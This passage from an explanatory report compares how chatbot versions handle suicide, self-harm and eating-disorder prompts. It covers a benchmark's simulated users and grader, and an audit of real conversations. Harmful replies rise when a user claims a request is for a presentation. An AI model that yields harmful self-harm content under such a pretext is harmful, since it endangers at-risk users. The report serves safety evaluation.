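| The five rated high risk | Direct answers | 34% | 79% | 56% | 0% |
| Campaign group's prompts on suicide and self-harm | Harmful replies | 12% | 44% | 29% | 0.4% |
| All 30 of the group's prompts | Harmful replies | 20% | 52% | 43% | 6% |
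| The same 30, after the user says it is for a presentation | Harmful replies | 31% | 69% | 39% | 12% |

GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-5 in every row, and GPT-5.2 recovered only part of the loss. In OpenAI's own test of requests for self-harm instructions, GPT-5.1 Thinking had also scored lower than GPT-5 Thinking, but only by about three percentage points.

The large number of replies makes the results look more precise than they are. A rise from 12% to 44% on ten prompts amounts to about three prompts changing from always safe to always harmful. If three prompts changed in that direction and none in the other, an exact McNemar test would give a p-value of 0.25. Over all 30 prompts, the rise amounts to nine or ten prompts changing, and nine changes, all in that direction, would give a p-value of about 0.004. The evidence for a regression is therefore much stronger across the three subjects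 together than on suicide and self-harm alone.

Reasoning effort could also explain part of the difference. Stamatis and colleagues used each model's default setting, which may not be the same in every version. They could check this by running all three at the same setting.

The versions scored almost the same on the other two sets. All three GPT models passed every prompt about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders in SimpleSafetyTests, a 2023 set of plainly unsafe requests. They also passed at least 98.9% of the time in conversations designed to get around their safeguards. Testing on these two sets alone would not have revealed a notable regression.

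### An open benchmark for suicide risk

Open benchmarks let anyone repeat a comparison when a new model version comes out. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version of Spring Health's open test. The test has 100 simulated users, with 30 each at high, medium and low risk of suicide and 10 at no risk as a control group. The researchers recommend two conversations per user, with up to 30 turns each.

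An automated grader answers up to 35 questions about each conversation, most of them yes or no. It rates the chatbot on noticing signs of risk, asking about them, guiding the user to human help, being supportive, and staying within the limits of an AI. The questions are ordered from the most to the least serious failures, so the answers also show which failure lowered a rating.

Early simulated users wrote long, grammatical messages and thanked the chatbot profusely. To make them more realistic, the researchers changed the instructions so that users write less and leave when the conversation stops helping them.

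The main results cover one model from each of four developers, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, so they compare models from different developers rather than successive versions. A researcher looking for a regression would run the same benchmark on two versions from one developer.

That researcher would also have to check how many conversations each failure rate is based on. Belli and colleagues leave a conversation out of a rating when the rating does not apply, for instance when a user denies having suicidal thoughts. Suppose an old version has 150 relevant conversations and handles 30 badly, a failure rate of 20%. A new version asks about suicide so clumsily that more users deny having suicidal thoughts, so it has only 100 relevant conversations and handles 15 badly. Its failure rate falls to 15%, even though fewer people at risk have told it the truth. The published results also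 give the share of conversations left out, which would reveal the change.

### Why outside results can contradict a developer's

A developer and an outside group may disagree because they count different things as harm. Tests using the suicide questions from McBain and colleagues measure how often a model answers directly, which is dangerous for some questions and useful for others. The three GPT models answered all of the lowest-risk questions, such as how common suicide is, but Ash answered about 5% of them. Stamatis and colleagues credit Ash with adjusting its answers better as the risk rises. However, GPT-5 went from answering all of the lowest-risk questions to none of the highest-risk ones, while Ash avoided most questions at every risk level.

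Definitions can also differ for replies that are partly good. Anthropic grades its general test of harmful requests conservatively, and marks down some replies that discourage drug use but include practical detail. The same replies could pass under a standard that only required them to discourage the behaviour. A new version that gives longer answers may do better under one standard and worse under the other.

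Results also depend on how researchers access the model. Many outside tests use the API, where a model may run without the consumer app's system prompt and classifiers. The system prompt alone can change scores substantially, as Fable 5.1's 60% and 94% show. The API model may also be a different version from the one in the app. For example, a test of an earlier GPT-5 snapshot can't confirm or refute OpenAI's claims about its October 2025 update.

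Single-message tests and multi-turn tests can rank models differently. In Anthropic's September results, Mythos 5 had the highest score of the five models on single messages and the lowest in multi-turn conversations, though its multi-turn score was within the margin of error of the others. An outside group that tests single messages could therefore report progress while a developer's multi-turn test shows a decline, or the reverse.

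### Test prompts and 20,000 real conversations

Stamatis and colleagues also checked how Ash behaved with real users, who had agreed to share their data. They sampled 10,000 conversations from September 2025 and 10,000 from December. An automated grader checked each conversation four times for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Two clinical psychologists then read conversations the grader had flagged but Ash's separate safety classifier had missed, and a third settled disagreements.

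| | September | December |
|---|---|---|
| Grader runs needed to flag a conversation | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Flagged conversations | 576 | 224 |
| Already caught by the classifier | 300 | 156 |
| Sent to the psychologists | 276 | 68 |
| Judged to involve real risk | 45 | 35 |
| No crisis resources given | 3 | 0 |

All three failures concerned self-harm without suicidal thoughts. In one, the only sign was an abbreviation in the user's last message. No failures were found in December, but some may have been missed because the stricter flagging rule sent far fewer doubtful conversations to the psychologists.

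The researchers conclude that failure rates on the test prompts were far higher than in real use. This conclusion depends heavily on which conversations are counted. The three failures are 0.015% of all conversations, but most conversations involved no risk. They are 0.38% of the 800 flagged conversations, almost the same as Ash's 0.4% on the campaign group's prompts about suicide and self-harm. Among the 80 risky conversations that the classifier missed, where the model had to respond without the classifier's help, the failure rate was 3.8%.

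The tests and the audit also measured different things. The tests covered the model alone and counted harmful content or direct answers, while the audit covered the whole product and checked only whether the user received crisis resources. A reply that gave a hotline number but encouraged self-harm would therefore not have counted as a failure in the audit. No one reviewed the conversations that both the grader and the classifier missed, so the authors call their failure rate a lower bound.

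The audit does include a kind of conversation that a fixed set of 30 prompts is unlikely to contain. One user had developed a private code of shapes and colours for self-harm and how close they were to it. The classifier missed the later coded messages, but the model interpreted them correctly and gave crisis resources.

When a small test is used to compare versions, predicting which version will do better matters more than predicting the exact failure rate. The audit doesn't show whether small tests can do this, because it did not compare two versions of Ash and included no real conversations with the GPT models. In OpenAI's replay study, which offers more direct evidence, the challenge sets correctly predicted the direction of change only a little more than half the time.

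### What outsiders can't check

Developers remove old versions from consumer apps, often before researchers have tested them there. Nobody outside OpenAI can now measure how GPT-4o behaved in ChatGPT with the system prompt, memory and safeguards its users had. An older model may remain available through the API, but the API is not always a stable reference either. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* reports a complete reversal in behaviour between tests run two months apart on the same API endpoint (the address to which programmers send requests). Without a record of what the developer changed, outsiders can't tell which version produced each result.

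Outside researchers can partly reproduce Claude.ai in an API test by adding the system prompts Anthropic publishes, but this does not reproduce its classifiers. Transluce got closer to testing the consumer products through special access to three developers' apps, and it published a template of the legal agreements it signed.

The largest remaining gap is in live data. The anonymised usage information that OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce does not show how often replies fail, or whether that rate changed after an update. Public collections such as WildChat are too small to measure failures this rare. When OpenAI reports that a regression on its challenge set did not appear in live use, outsiders have no counts to check this against.

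Archived replies can preserve some evidence about models that developers later withdraw. Transluce has released its transcripts, grading results, simulated users and rubrics, so researchers can regrade the old replies if standards change. It also plans to publish its evaluation tools by the end of 2026, according to Axios. Others could then test later versions with the same simulated users and compare the results with the archived conversations.
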